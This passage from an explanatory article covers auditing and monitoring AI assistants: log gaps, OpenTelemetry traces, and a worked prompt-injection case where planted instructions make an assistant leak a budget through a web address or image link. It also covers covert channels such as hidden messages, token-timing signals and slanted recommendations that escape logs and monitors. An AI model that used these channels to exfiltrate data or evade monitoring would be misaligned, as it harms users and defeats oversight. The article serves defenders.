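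Office 365 for IT Pros tried a similar request after the fix, and the entry correctly listed the files. This is good evidence that Microsoft closed this gap, but one test doesn't rule out others. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes another gap, in Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants. For at least four weeks in 2025, the log omitted some actions by administrators, including changes to an assistant's logging settings. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but in March 2026 two of the four affected types of action were again missing from some logs.

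An operator can look for such gaps by having the assistant open test files and checking that each access appears in the log. If 300 test requests all produce complete entries, the formula for rare behaviour rules out, with 95% confidence, a gap that affects more than 1 in 100 requests of the kind tested. The test requests need varied wording because Korman's gap depended on how the user phrased the request.

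### What a fuller trace adds

Copilot's entries mainly record who used which documents. Companies that build their own assistants often want to know what the software did at each step, and many follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs record their activity. In OpenTelemetry, a trace covers one request and divides it into timed steps called spans. In the project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each model call's name combines the operation type and the model name. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, explains that tool calls and an agent's other steps get their own spans, and that standard measurements cover token counts and durations.

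Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional. An operator who switches it on can store the whole chat history that the model received, including the tool calls it made, as an OpenTelemetry example shows. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also makes it optional to record the descriptions of the available tools. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any recording software that could capture prompts and answers to let operators turn this off, and listed privacy as the first reason.

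Suppose an employee at a housing association asks its assistant to compare two boiler quotes. The assistant searches the employee's mailbox and files, and reads both quotes and the budget spreadsheet. Firm A's quote contains planted instructions, so the assistant also opens a page on Firm A's server, using an address that ends in "budget=40000". It then gives the employee an accurate comparison. The table shows what an investigator could learn from a log entry like Copilot's and from an OpenTelemetry trace.

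| Question | Copilot-style entry | Trace without text | Trace with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and when? | Both | The time; the user only if the operator adds it | The time; the user only if the operator adds it |
| What did the assistant read? | Names of the quotes and the spreadsheet | Only that it ran a search | The contents of all three |
| Did it contact another site? | At most that it used the web | That it opened a page | The full address, including the budget |
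| What did it tell the employee? | Number of the answer, whose text is stored separately | Length in tokens | The full answer |
| Why did it open the page? | A flag, if a filter caught the instructions | No evidence | Firm A's instructions |

Even without text, the trace contains a weak clue. Comparing two emailed quotes shouldn't require opening a web page, though a careful assistant might check a firm's website for the terms of its guarantee. The full address is much stronger evidence because it includes the budget, which a legitimate request wouldn't need.

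The Copilot-style entry is more useful for finding other victims. Once the investigator knows which email caused the leak, they can use these entries, but not traces without text, to search the whole association for every exchange in which the assistant read it.

Both records can miss data that leaves by another route. If the assistant puts the budget in the address of an image, as in EchoLeak, there is no separate tool call. The address is in the text of the answer, and the request for the image appears in the employee's browser or network records. None of the common fields Microsoft lists would contain the address. Operators therefore also need network records, including those of any server that opens links or runs programs for the assistant.

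### Compromises that look normal in the log

Logged tool calls and outgoing addresses can expose a visible leak, but a slanted answer leaves no unusual field in the log. If the assistant recommends Firm A, the trace stores the recommendation with an ordinary model name, token count and duration. An email with a hidden message also looks normal, because the log contains its full text but not the key needed to decode it. A trace that times only the whole reply doesn't record a signal hidden in the delays between tokens, though it may show a slower answer. An intruder who copies prompts at the provider changes nothing in the operator's log.

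Stored conversations can still become useful once an auditor has a specific suspicion. If they suspect Firm A, for example, they can take 200 old conversations in which the quotes were close, swap the firms' names and run both versions through the same model. This is a better test than counting past recommendations, because Firm A may have won many of those comparisons fairly. It also uses real customers' questions, which are more likely than invented ones to meet an unknown activation condition. The auditor needs the exact model version, which Copilot's entries and many traces identify, and the operator must still be able to run it.

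An investigator with the key to a hidden code could decode every stored email. The longer the secret, the more convincing a match would be. An innocent email would decode to a particular 37-bit phone number by chance about once in 137 billion tries, so a single match with the customer's own number would be convincing. A budget takes only 7 bits, so about 8 of every 1,000 innocent emails would match their customer's budget by chance. The chance of three innocent emails in a row matching would be about 1 in 2 million.

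Decoding a hidden message requires the exact original text. Many operators remove names and addresses from stored conversations to protect privacy. A missing word shifts every later bit, so an investigator could recover only the part of the message before the first deletion. Even an accurate summary of the conversation would be useless for decoding.

A log also helps after a provider admits to a breach, as Phala did. A customer whose log includes the provider and time of each conversation can list the ones that went to Phala while the intruder had access. If the log also includes the text of those conversations, the customer can see which passwords to change and whom to warn. Without the text, the customer has to assume that everything its users might have typed was exposed.

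### When the log or its supplier leaks

Keeping this text gives attackers another place to steal it from. Companies also often send their assistants' traffic through a gateway or share usage data with an analytics company. Two incidents show the risk of relying on such suppliers, although neither is known to have exposed any conversations.

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a company use models from many providers through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), an attacker published two altered versions on 24 March 2026 in the public index from which Python programmers install software. The altered code searched the computer it ran on for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to servers and other secrets. It encrypted them and sent them to a site that had LiteLLM's name in its address but did not belong to the company.

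LiteLLM does not list prompts or logs among the stolen data. A stolen database password might have let the attacker read conversations stored in that database, but the company doesn't report that this happened. The altered versions were available for about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the software during a window of more than five hours to check. Customers who used its official packaged version or its cloud service were not affected.

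A log of the gateway's model calls would have done little to help detect the theft, because the malicious code did not need to call a model. Build logs, which record the software a company installs, were more useful. LiteLLM published scripts that search them for the two version numbers, and listed traffic to the false address as another sign of infection. As with a suspected firm or a known key, investigators who knew what to search for could find evidence in old records that had looked harmless.

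Mixpanel supplied web analytics for OpenAI's developer site. An intruder exported a set of its data, which Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 and shared with OpenAI 16 days later. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists the data that may have leaked:

- names and email addresses
- approximate locations
- browsers and operating systems
- the websites from which users had arrived
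- account or organisation numbers

The leaked data belonged to users of OpenAI's developer site and, as OpenAI later clarified, to a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer site. No chats, prompts, responses, passwords, keys or payment details leaked. OpenAI warned that criminals could use the data to write convincing fraudulent emails, and stopped using Mixpanel.

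The damage was limited because Mixpanel didn't have the conversations. An operator can likewise send an analytics company token counts and durations but keep the text on its own systems. Stored text can also be exposed, as samples of prompts were in Together AI's breach.

### How long to keep the text

An operator that stores no conversations can't leak them, but it also can't decode an old email or repeat an old comparison. The right retention period depends on how long a compromise is likely to stay hidden. With the default of 180 days, a customer who read about EchoLeak when it became public on 11 June 2025 could have searched entries back to mid-December 2024. Those entries would cover the months after Aim Labs privately warned Microsoft, but not any attack from the previous autumn.

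Canary tokens can take even longer to trigger an alert. If the homeowner's single-use address receives its first marketing email seven months after the conversation, a log with the default retention period will no longer contain the entry for that conversation.

Storing text for years creates problems beyond the risk of theft. Office 365 for IT Pros relays the law firm Redgrave's warning that Copilot's records could widen the search for evidence in a lawsuit. If an entry shows that Copilot opened a file, even briefly, while preparing an answer, the other side may demand the file. Employees may also object to a searchable record of everything they have asked, especially if they have used the assistant for a health or personnel problem.

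Microsoft lets Copilot Studio customers use retention policies to avoid keeping the text of messages. Customers who do this still have evidence of who used the assistant and which files it accessed, but they lose most of what they would need to investigate whether its answers were slanted or contained hidden messages.

Zero retention at the provider has a similar effect if the operator also keeps no text, because then nobody has a copy. But an operator can ask its provider to store nothing and still keep the conversations itself, under its own encryption and access rules. This leaves fewer companies with stored copies.

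A sensible compromise for most operators is to keep file names, tool names, model versions and timings for a year or more, and the exact text for a shorter period. Full outgoing addresses are best kept only as long as the text, since an address that reveals a leak also contains the leaked data. When somebody reports a suspicious answer or a breached provider, the operator can suspend deletion for the affected conversations. How long to keep the text is a matter of judgement. A clinic may have good reason to choose 30 days, while a company whose assistant makes large purchases may prefer the full year.

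### How often monitors find a problem

A busy service produces too many conversations for people to read, so most operators would have to use a model to search the log. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's reasoning models can find previously unknown faults by looking at how users respond. A complaint or a correction points the model to an answer that went wrong. This method is better at finding visible mistakes than hidden loyalties. The homeowner who receives a clear and accurate comparison thanks the assistant and chooses Firm A, so the log contains no complaint for the model to find.

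OpenAI also monitors the AI agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK reports that an earlier version of the monitor, from March 2026, had a perfect score in tests where an agent tried to sabotage code changes. OpenAI noted that these tests were easier for the monitor than real use. The monitor also found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise, but OpenAI could not yet say with confidence how many it missed in real traffic. That number is hard to get because nobody knows the total number of cases.

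OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's newer system, which has four automated layers. Probes read the model's activations, a second model reviews activity, an agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. An operator who rents a model can copy only part of this, because the probes need access to the model's internals.

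Defenders use several layers of detection to reduce false alarms. Suppose the assistant leaks data in 100 out of a million conversations. Suppose also that each layer catches 90% of the leaks that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the clean conversations.

| After | Real leaks still flagged | Clean conversations still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
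| Two layers | 81 | 400 | 17% |
| Three layers | 73 | 8 | 90% |

Three layers reduce about 20,000 flags to 81, which a small team could read in a day or two, but they miss 27 of the 100 leaks. These error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the layers make independent mistakes. Monitors that read the same text and come from the same developer probably make many of the same mistakes. A leak through an image address might get past all three layers if none of them checks addresses.

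*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside test, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as of July.

No published study appears to have measured how often an operator would detect a compromised assistant from logs like Copilot's. The closest figures come from judges that read single replies. One of them, o3, missed about half of the covert agendas. Logs also include details such as tool calls and file accesses, so a monitor that reads them should be better at detecting leaks. These details add almost nothing when the assistant slightly favors one of two similar quotes.

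Operators can test a monitor by adding simulated leaks to the log and counting how many it flags. If the monitor flags 100 out of 100, its true miss rate for leaks of that kind is probably below 3%. OpenAI tests its system similarly, using recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The result applies only to attacks that somebody has thought to simulate, and a test set built before ReLeak might not have included leaks through saved documents.
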